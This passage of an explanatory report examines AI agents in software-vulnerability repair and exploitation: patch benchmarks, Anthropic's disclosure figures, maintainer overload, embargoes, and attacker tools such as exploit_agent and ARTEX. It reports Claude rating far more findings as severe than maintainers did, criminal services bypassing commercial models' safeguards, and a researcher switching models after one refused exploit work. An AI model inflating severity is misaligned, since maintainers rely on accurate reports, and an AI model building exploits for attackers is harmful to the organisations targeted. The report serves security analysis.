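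The researchers also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code, to keep agents from reproducing published fixes from memory. On an older benchmark, about 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own, although some of those flaws may have only one obvious fix.

For each flaw, the researchers generated more inputs that triggered the same fault, typically dozens, along with harmless inputs. A patch had to stop all of the crashes, pass the project's tests, and produce the same output on the harmless inputs as a reference repair they had checked by hand.

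| Agent | Stopped the reported crash | Stopped the related crashes too | Preserved normal behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, Team Atlanta's competition system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |

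About 39% of the Codex patches that stopped the reported crash failed a stricter check. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent, and raising the spending limit as much as fivefold made little difference.

These failure rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose flaws with a distant cause. The test may also reject some reasonable patches whose output differs from the reference output. But about 20 minutes of generating inputs cannot reveal every remaining way to trigger a flaw, so some patches that passed may be incomplete.

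Le and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran AI-written patches for 112 real bugs through the tests that maintainers had written alongside their own fixes. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 90.2% of the crashes, but only 60.7% of its patches passed the maintainers' tests. About a third of its crash-stopping patches failed, compared with 44% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.0. Some may have failed because of a design choice that the agent had no way of knowing. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so the gap may now be smaller.

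Even strict tests can miss differences that experts notice. Wang and colleagues compared their own repair agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 flaws. The two agents' results were statistically indistinguishable on the original crashes, the existing tests and newly generated crashing inputs. Experts who didn't know which agent had written which patch then compared the patches for the 144 flaws that both had apparently repaired. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 47% of cases and Codex's in 27%, and rated the rest equal.

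Human developers make the same mistakes, though apparently less often. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% not fully removing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. That finding rests on a different way of judging patches, so it is only a rough benchmark for agents.

### CodeMender in use

When Google DeepMind (2025) launched its repair agent, CodeMender, it reported that the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, including projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. These fixes are better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score because they became part of real projects. But the total doesn't show how many other patches reviewers or maintainers rejected.

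Google began offering CodeMender to companies in July 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, writes that the agent now builds and runs test exploits in an isolated environment to confirm that a flaw is real. A language model also judges whether the repair follows the customer's rules and keeps the program working as intended. Developers receive the repair as a proposed change to review.

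Later that month, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that tests open-source programs with unusual inputs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that eligible reports of memory flaws in C and C++ programs can now arrive with a patch. CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel and checks that its patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. Google's engineers also review every proposed patch during the beta phase. Kilian and Ingram don't report how many patches the engineers reject, a figure that would help show how far the automated checks can be trusted.

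In Google's newest result, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 71.0% for automated patching on the benchmark CWE-bench, according to DeepMind figures quoted in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits* (O'Shei, 2026). O'Shei doesn't explain how patches are checked for correctness, so the score is hard to compare with PatchBench results.

### What automation leaves to people

Some choices depend on what the maintainers want their program to do. In the invented example, the program could safely shorten a long name to 16 characters or refuse it. Shortening is more convenient, but two customers whose names begin with the same 16 characters would then look identical. The crash report doesn't show which option the maintainers would prefer.

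A fix also has to account for people who depend on the program's current behaviour. For example, other software may rely on PHP accepting mixed types in `range()`, even if no test covers it. CSET points out that a correct patch can also be too slow if it adds work to code that runs many times a second. Agents can help by running more tests, but somebody must decide which old behaviour to preserve and how much slowdown to accept.

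Maintainers remain responsible for a change after they accept it, so they have to understand it well enough to maintain it and to answer users if it breaks something. Some projects also restrict AI-written code. Google checks each project's rules and withholds CodeMender's patches from projects that forbid it.

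## From report to installed fix

After an agent finds a flaw and drafts a repair, people still have to check the finding, report it, accept a patch and install it. Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed record of how far its findings in open-source software get through this process and where they are delayed.

### Anthropic's findings, stage by stage

Anthropic scans open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The models produce candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. An outside security firm, one of six, tries to reproduce a candidate and judges its severity. If the candidate is real, the firm writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them. The table compares Anthropic's (2026) figures from 22 May with those on its dashboard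 of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
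| Patched, as a share of all reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between May and November. But the number without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three.

Many of the reports were too recent for a low patch rate to mean much. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public list of findings after an update in late August. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts about 2,300 findings that maintainers had received or fixed by then. If that list was complete, more than half of the reports in the November total were less than ten weeks old, and maintainers usually get 90 days to release a fix. But even if all 629 patches went to the older reports, only about 27% of those had been fixed after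 more than two months.

Dividing one row of the table by the row above can mislead, because the stages don't form a strict sequence. Most reports skipped the outside review. The confirmed findings include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers will decide not to fix. Anthropic counts a patch whether or not the maintainer replied. The totals can also fall. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three were lower in November than in October, after the company removed duplicates of its own findings and some reports it had withdrawn.

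By November, Anthropic had reported 13% of candidates to maintainers, and it says human review limits the pace. Confirmed flaws wait too, because the company and its partners lack the capacity to report them all. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear. The models have since produced candidates faster than Anthropic has reported them, and the same calculation with the November figures gives about four years. The real backlog is smaller, because many candidates would turn out to be false or duplicates, but it is growing.

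### An outside check of the public ledger

Anthropic's ledger of findings lets outsiders check some of its claims later. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a fingerprint computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details are the ones Anthropic originally recorded.

Garrity found that the ledger and the dashboard didn't agree. In June the ledger listed 27 fixed flaws, while the dashboard counted 88 published advisories. In late August the figures were 202 and 421. Timing could explain part of this gap, since Anthropic withholds details for a while after a patch appears. It is a less convincing explanation for why Anthropic's separate list of CVE identifiers had 70 entries while the main ledger had 82.

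The August ledger also contained 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In a similar case, the security company AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's definition excludes such fixes from its patched total, but they show that a finding can lose its value while it waits for review.

Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings are real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. The ledger counts are weaker evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and has to compute a new hash. A finding can also be real even if a maintainer wouldn't call it a vulnerability.

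### What maintainers receive

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that comes with Windows and macOS. In October 2026, the project joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source code and sends the results to the code's maintainers. The first batch arrived on 5 November and contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. As Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it described.

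The reported problem existed in 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, which is close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirm. Curl's maintainers also ask whether the problem could realistically hurt anyone, and 11% of the reports met that standard. The batch is an extreme case, since 80% of it turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl earlier in the year. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and curl had recently raised its own threshold.

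Curl's maintainers can't ignore such reports, because the same scanner had already found one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The maintainers received the report on 15 September and confirmed it within hours. They cut two weeks from the release schedule and published the fix on 14 October. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the same release would fix 21 less serious flaws.

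A year earlier, the main complaint about AI-written reports was that they were wrong. Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026 because it was receiving too many poor ones, and AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026) puts the valid share of curl's AI-generated submissions below 5%. Stenberg says the poor reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Curl's problem is now the number of credible reports. In May it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. The reports are also very long, so they take more work to read.

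Other projects report the same change. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer whom Willison also quotes, says the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years ago and five to ten a day in early 2026. He says most were correct and the team had to bring in more maintainers. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

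Duplicate reports take up much of the extra time. In May, Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Tom's Hardware explains in *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* that reporters can't see what others have sent to the private list, so maintainers had to direct them to fixes that were weeks old. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, was less worried. In an interview that Briefly summarises in *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore*, he said the kernel could handle the increase because its team is large and spread out. The two views are compatible if the kernel has enough people to fix the bugs but too few to sort the reports on one private list.

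Duplicates also weaken Rescorla's doubt about the value of finding flaws, because they suggest that others, including attackers, could often have found the same flaw. That strengthens the case for reporting it, but it doesn't give maintainers more time.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. This probably understates the time, because maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them, and the average did not yet include the slowest cases. The share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November.

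Projects have changed their reporting rules to cope. Curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, and its maintainers spent the month resting and working on neglected features. Stenberg knew of no emergency during the break but said it was too early to rule out harm. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of its reports had fallen below high severity. Stenberg accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to use minor flaws before a release. The Linux kernel project now tells people who find bugs with AI to contact the responsible maintainer directly unless the flaw is serious and attackers could readily exploit it, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026).

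### Companies that fix their own code

Companies can patch vulnerabilities much faster when the code is their own. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers patched about three Anthropic-reported flaws a day between May and November.

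The main reason is that the company that receives the finding can also change the code. An open-source finding goes to a maintainer, sometimes through an outside firm. The maintainer is often a volunteer and may have dozens of other findings waiting. Everyone involved must keep the finding secret until a fix is ready. In Claude Security, each finding comes with a patch on a separate copy of the code for the customer's developers to review. Anthropic's *Claude Security* states that nothing ships without the customer's approval. The developers know the code, are paid to maintain it, and can set their own deadline.

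However, the two rates aren't a fair test of speed. Anthropic hasn't said how many companies contributed to the 2,100 patches, how serious the flaws were or how many findings customers left unfixed. Nobody outside those companies can check the patches. Also, a business that patches its own program protects only that program's users, while a repair to a shared library can protect thousands of products.

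Companies also face the open-source bottleneck when the flaw is in code they don't maintain. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix.

### Money, shared triage and ready-made patches

**Funding.** *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects at the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. daily.dev's *Linux Foundation announces $12.5M for open source security* describes a larger grant from seven technology companies and labs, partly to help maintainers sort AI-generated reports. In August Anthropic added $35 million in Claude credits, which according to TNW (2026) will support patching, automation that other projects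 can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. The credits can pay for a model to draft and test a patch, but not for a volunteer's time reviewing it.

Funding produced a fix in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a security audit of PHP in 2024, and follow-up work revealed early signs of a problem behind what proved to be a critical vulnerability. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) credits paid engineers with making the intensive repair work possible, which had to avoid breaking existing websites and third-party extensions. The fix came out in October 2026, about two years after the audit, and the PHP Foundation has acknowledged that a lack of resources and weaknesses in its decision-making contributed to the delay.

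**Shared triage.** Chainguard launched a coalition called Athena in June 2026 to stop many organisations from reporting the same flaws separately. Members pool their findings, and the coalition removes duplicates and prepares fixes in secret. Security companies in the group get early details so they can block attacks before a patch is available. Athena then passes the findings to Akrites, a response team that the Linux Foundation (2026) set up the same month, so maintainers hear from one partner. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites can maintain it as a last resort.

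Chainguard (2026) reported that Athena had processed more than 40,000 findings within three weeks, 42% of them high or critical. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), a later status report from the company published in The Hacker News, says the findings covered more than 500 projects and the coalition had produced more than 2,000 patches. The coalition planned to start public disclosure on 28 September with about 50 findings, all of them minor. "Generating fixes was never the bottleneck," the company wrote. The first batch was deliberately small, and the most dangerous flaws go through Akrites in secret, so the 50 findings don't reflect everything Athena has achieved. Still, the published figures mostly cover findings received and patches produced, not how many patches reached users.

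Poireault lists five such industry efforts that began within about two months, as well as Gold Eagle, a US government programme to receive and patch vulnerabilities. If these programmes don't share their findings, maintainers could start to get duplicate reports from coalitions instead of individual researchers. Athena's arrangement with Akrites should reduce that risk for the findings that pass through it.

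**Reports that arrive with a patch.** Torvalds has asked people who find bugs with AI to "create a patch too" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*). Stenberg gives the same advice in a guide for people who report flaws. He says even an imperfect patch helps maintainers understand the problem. He adds that maintainers can turn an attached reproducer (a small program that triggers the flaw) into a permanent test.

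Kroah-Hartman asked a model for 60 kernel patches, using what he called a very simple prompt. According to AI Beat, about two-thirds were correct, and even the wrong ones pointed to a real problem. In curl's batch of 45 reports, some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the results. An attached patch saves a maintainer some of the work of writing a fix, but the maintainer still has to review it because many patches that pass automated checks are wrong.

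### Getting the fix installed

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if users have not installed it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that a browser or app uses to check that it has reached a bank's real website. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, so the dashboard counts it as patched, but a device that contains wolfSSL stays vulnerable until its software includes the corrected version.

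The PHP fixes show how large the remaining group can be. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released patches for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Attackers had begun exploiting them four days earlier, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. The patches cover the four newest branches of PHP, starting with version 8.2, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that version 8.1 and older get no official fix. Cran (2026) found in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* that about three in four of the PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older.

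The owners of those servers can't just install the official patch. They have to move to a newer branch, which may break their website, or get an unofficial fix from someone else. Cran's figure may overstate the number of vulnerable servers, because some software suppliers fix an old version without changing the version number it displays. Well-run servers may also be more likely to hide their version.

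In other cases, the owner knows about the flaw but somebody else has to supply the fix. Staff at a large US power infrastructure company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library that their vulnerability scanner had found on a Windows machine. He couldn't, because thousands of Windows applications include their own copy of the library, and only the company that built the application could safely replace this one. The staff first had to find out which application it belonged to.

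Owners may also not know that they need a fix. Developers sometimes remove a flaw from the current version of their software without giving it a CVE identifier, perhaps because they didn't realise that it was a security problem. Most scanners look for those identifiers, so they don't flag older versions that still contain the flaw. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* says that this applies to a large share of the vulnerabilities the coalition handles. All of Athena's first 50 disclosures were of this kind. For each one, the coalition planned to publish a notice that scanners can read, along with a patch for the old version if the project wouldn't accept one.

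Version counts like Cran's show how many servers run outdated versions, but not how long their owners take to update them. Censys measures that delay more directly for PHP by scanning the same services repeatedly and recording the day each one first reports a fixed version. The upgrade must have happened between that scan and the previous one. This method misses services that hide their version and software inside companies' private networks. The study of delays in Android's kernel avoided both problems by comparing public code, but it covered only the kernel's developers, not the phone owners who install the updates.

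## How attackers use agents and published fixes

While some owners wait to install a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software, which is called diffing, to learn roughly where the flaw was. This spares them most of the search, but they still have to work out how to exploit the flaw. Security specialists call a flaw with a published fix an n-day, because it has been public for some number of days.

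Agents are well suited to exploiting N-days, because a patch helps them much as the flaw descriptions do in CyberGym, where Microsoft's system reproduced most of the flaws. Exploiting a flaw is harder than reproducing it, but The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that a security researcher named Anand used a language model to build a working exploit from published patches for React, a widely used web framework. Experienced specialists used to need days for such work.

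Defensive fleets create more n-days. Every fix they contribute to an open-source program is public, so attackers can read it the same day users can.

### A system that turned patches into attacks

The clearest evidence from real attacks comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how hackers use AI. Its November edition describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on a staging server that attackers had left open to the internet. Attackers use staging servers to keep tools and stolen data.

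*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, an AI framework that continually compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it. It was connected to several of the strongest commercial models and to others that ran locally.

Google directly observed the software and the stolen data stored beside it. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, which let an attacker control a hacked web server remotely. The operators' identity can only be inferred. Comments in the code were in Russian, and data about victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, but Google named no group or state. The system was labelled a "pilot" in one comment (Markovic, 2026, *Google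 finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), so it may have been an early trial.

Press accounts differ on how much of the attack ran without a person. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human took part at any stage. The Google sentence he quotes covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and Markovic also limits the claim to turning a patch into a working attack. The narrower claim is safer because a person may have run the other scripts, and some of the stolen data may have come from guessed passwords rather than from exploit_agent.

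Even the narrower claim describes a recent change, because two months earlier Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Google predicts that attackers may find it more efficient to use models on patched flaws than on zero-days, because patched flaws leave a limited amount of material to study.

Attacks on PaperCut's print-management software show how quickly exploitation can spread once a flaw is disclosed. In late August 2026, attackers were already exploiting two PaperCut flaws as zero-days. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits written by language models. At one organisation, the attacker took over the administrator account for the whole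 network within minutes. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) describes what appears to be the same campaign and attributes it to a suspected Russian speaker.

Many AI-written exploits fail. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of October's PHP patches, and that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. But attackers need only one that works, and defenders may have to test many to find the dangerous ones.

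### Why embargoes are harder to keep

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Jericho (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* why a flaw that affects two companies' products needs an embargo. If one company publishes its fix early, outsiders can study it and attack the other company's customers, who have no patch yet.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that embargoes no longer give open-source projects much time. He bases this on a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, that could let a web request reach files outside the intended folder.

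Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, writes that Madhavapeddy privately received a report of the flaw, which a model had found. Before fixing it, he gave his own agent only a rough hint about which part of the code to examine. In under a minute, the agent built an exploit that worked against a test server on his machine. It also found several related problems. Willison (2026) adds that Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

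He then posted his fix publicly for other developers to review. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tested for the same kind of flaw. The corrected version of cohttp came out on 22 August, eight days after he posted the fix.

The ten-minute delay is the weaker part of the evidence. Automated scanners constantly test public websites for this common kind of flaw, so the requests could have been a coincidence. A count of similar requests in the days before the fix would help rule that out. The agent's success is more convincing because other people can repeat the experiment, although a rough hint may not be enough to find a subtler flaw in a larger program.

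The two observations call for different responses. Maintainers can keep attackers from reading a fix before its release by preparing it privately and publishing it with the new version. That doesn't help if a rumour is enough to find the flaw. In that case, even advance notice of a serious fix, such as the one curl published before its October release, could show attackers where to look. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's conclusion as a need for faster patching and release.

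As a compromise, Linux developers have tried publishing fixes without mentioning that they matter for security. jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a case in which the people who knew about a serious flaw agreed to say nothing for a few days after the fix was public. Someone else noticed the change, realised what it meant and disclosed the flaw publicly, which ended the embargo. Agents that read every public change make this kind of discovery more likely.

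Attackers can also look for fixes that never reached users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's development version but not in the version people install. These flaws used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. The public fix reveals the flaw while users still have no fixed version to install.

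Heavy workloads strain embargoes further. A developer writing on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) warns that the flood of private reports is causing more accidental leaks. Some developers also paste these reports into public AI services to save time. The developer suggests making some reports public immediately, partly so that more people can help with the fix.

The maintainers of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month this summer. A maintainer quoted by Willison says CVE identifiers used to arrive in two or three days and now take three or four weeks, so rclone publishes fixes without them. Attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix, but most scanners that owners use to learn what to patch rely on the identifier.

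Some embargoes fail because people want publicity. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) complains that security companies published details of a serious flaw about six hours early, before the patch was out. In *This Week In Security*, Kershaw (2026) reports two leaks of flaws found by the research firm Calif. One forced PHP's maintainers to rush out their October release, and the other came in November. Such leaks would have done less harm when exploits took longer to write.

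### What a negative average means

Mandiant estimates that exploitation begins, on average, seven days before the patch. This average depends heavily on which flaws are included. An attack that starts before the patch counts as a negative number of days, so a few long-running secret attacks can pull the mean below zero. The estimate therefore does not by itself show that attackers have become much faster.

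Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws 60 days before the patch, four days before it, and then one, four and 24 days after it.

| Flaws counted | Mean delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| All five | −7 days | 1 day |
| All except the one exploited 60 days early | 6.25 days | 2.5 days |
| Only the three first exploited after the patch | 9.7 days | 4 days |
| All five, and a sixth first exploited a year after the patch | 55 days | 2.5 days |

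The sixth flaw shows why recent figures can make exploitation look faster than it is. If attackers first use a 2025 flaw in 2028, an average published in 2026 leaves it out. The average also excludes flaws that nobody exploits, because they have no delay to measure.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's independent data allow only a limited check on Mandiant's figure, because most of their exploited flaws lack a dated patch.

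Google's counts suggest that zero-day attacks have become more common. Otto reports 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of about 11 earlier that year and eight in 2025. August may have been an unusual month. Markovic also notes that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August, so the increase doesn't show that attackers are more likely to exploit any given flaw.

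More zero-day attacks would lower Mandiant's mean delay even if attackers took as long as before to learn from a patch, so the mean is weak evidence about how agents affect n-days. The median delay among flaws first exploited after their patch would be more useful.

### Which agents and models attackers use

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The agent did most of the technical work, and people stepped in for important decisions. That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that used AI to change its behaviour during an attack. Most attackers, though, still used AI as an assistant. In February 2026, Google mainly reported that AI saved attackers time in researching targets, deceiving people and writing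 malware.

By May, Google had found what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their own errors probably interfered. Google told the tool's developer, who fixed the flaw.

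A September case involved much less human work. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attacker who took over an organisation's cloud servers and ran a group of agents on them. Using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions, the attacker planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes the model in such attacks as a participant rather than an adviser.

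Attackers don't have to build the harness either. Several open-source ones exist for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. The best known is ARTEX. Markovic reports an FBI warning that attackers have used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. In late October, Google and Mandiant published advice on defending against it in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). Other attackers have used similar tools. One used CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and another adapted PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia.

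The attackers using these tools include criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups. For now, the tools can find and exploit simple flaws, and they leave obvious traces. Google says the attackers are giving up stealth for speed, and it expects later versions of the tools to be harder to detect.

Attackers use both commercial models and models they can run themselves. The Next Web reports that APT27, a group linked to China, used Google's Gemini to speed up work on a tool that hides where an intrusion comes from. Google also found criminal services that claimed to offer their own models but relied on commercial ones whose safeguards they had bypassed. The exploit_agent system used both commercial and local models, so blocking its commercial accounts would have left it with the local ones.

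Nobody knows whether attackers use hosted or local models more. Google can see how people use Gemini, but it learns about a local model only when it finds an attacker's server or investigates a break-in. Its reports therefore probably understate the use of local models.

### Stolen passwords and old flaws

Google says that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers relying on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. If so, faster exploit writing may matter less than it seems, because an attacker with a valid password doesn't need an exploit, and a server left unpatched for years was already vulnerable before agents existed.

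The effect depends on how quickly an owner installs patches. Suppose attackers need 14 days after a patch is released to write an exploit, and agents cut that to one day.

| Patch installed after | Days open with the slower exploit | Days open with the faster exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1 | 14 |
| 365 days | 351 | 364 |

Exposure grows by about 4% for the careless owner and fourteenfold for the careful one. Faster exploit writing therefore does the most damage to organisations that used to patch fast enough.

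Attackers could also use a wider range of old flaws if exploits took less work to write. The Qualys count suggests that attackers use only a small share of disclosed flaws. Some of the others were probably safe only because an exploit wasn't worth a skilled person's time. When an agent can write one with little effort, less common software becomes a more worthwhile target, including programs whose owners have never had to patch quickly.

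Agents can also help attackers use stolen passwords, as September's six-hour campaign showed. Faster patching would do little against such attacks, because the passwords would still work.

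## Whether exposure has fallen

Agents have sped up both repairs and attacks, so neither change alone is enough to tell whether exposure has fallen. Defensive fleets succeed if attackers exploit fewer flaws, fewer systems are open to those flaws, or break-ins do less damage than would have been the case without the fleets. If other causes add 200 exploited flaws in a year and fleets prevent 100, the total still rises by 100, even though the fleets have helped.

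The number of open systems comes closest to exposure, but most statistics count flaws instead, because public catalogues list them.

### Published flaws

The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the monthly record was about 490. The same organisations published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

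The wider count of vulnerabilities has kept rising. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers every organisation that issues CVE identifiers, lists 17,223 flaws of all severities for November 2026, up from a monthly average of about 4,000 in 2025.

These figures show that people are finding and publishing many more flaws, but they don't show whether systems are safer. Part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws, as Epoch AI acknowledges, or from changes in reporting. For example, the Linux kernel project gained the right to issue its own CVE identifiers in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes that developers had copied into older versions. Heaton (2026), in *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk*, counts 8,053 recorded flaws in the Linux kernel and finds evidence that attackers have exploited under 1% of them.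 FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls, has 113, but attackers have exploited nearly a fifth. Linux gets much more scrutiny, and many of its flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine.

Counting only severe flaws doesn't solve this problem, because definitions of "severe" vary so much. In August 2026, 58% of the flaws in Epoch AI's wider count were rated high or critical. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google classed only about 3% of that month's flaws as high-risk.

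The timing is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview caused the rise. Poleg notes in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* that severe flaws were already increasing in February. Defenders used the model before its announcement, which may explain some of the early reports, but OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in late April and started its own programme for defenders two weeks later.

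### Exploited flaws

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November 2026, up 45% from 224 in the same period of 2025. Of the increase of 100, 80 came between August and late November.

The increase began before the newest models were released. Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reports that CISA added 187 flaws in 2023 and 186 in 2024. CISA added 245 in 2025.

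The number of published flaws grew 105% year over year, while the number catalogued as exploited grew 37%, according to Talos's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had exploited, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

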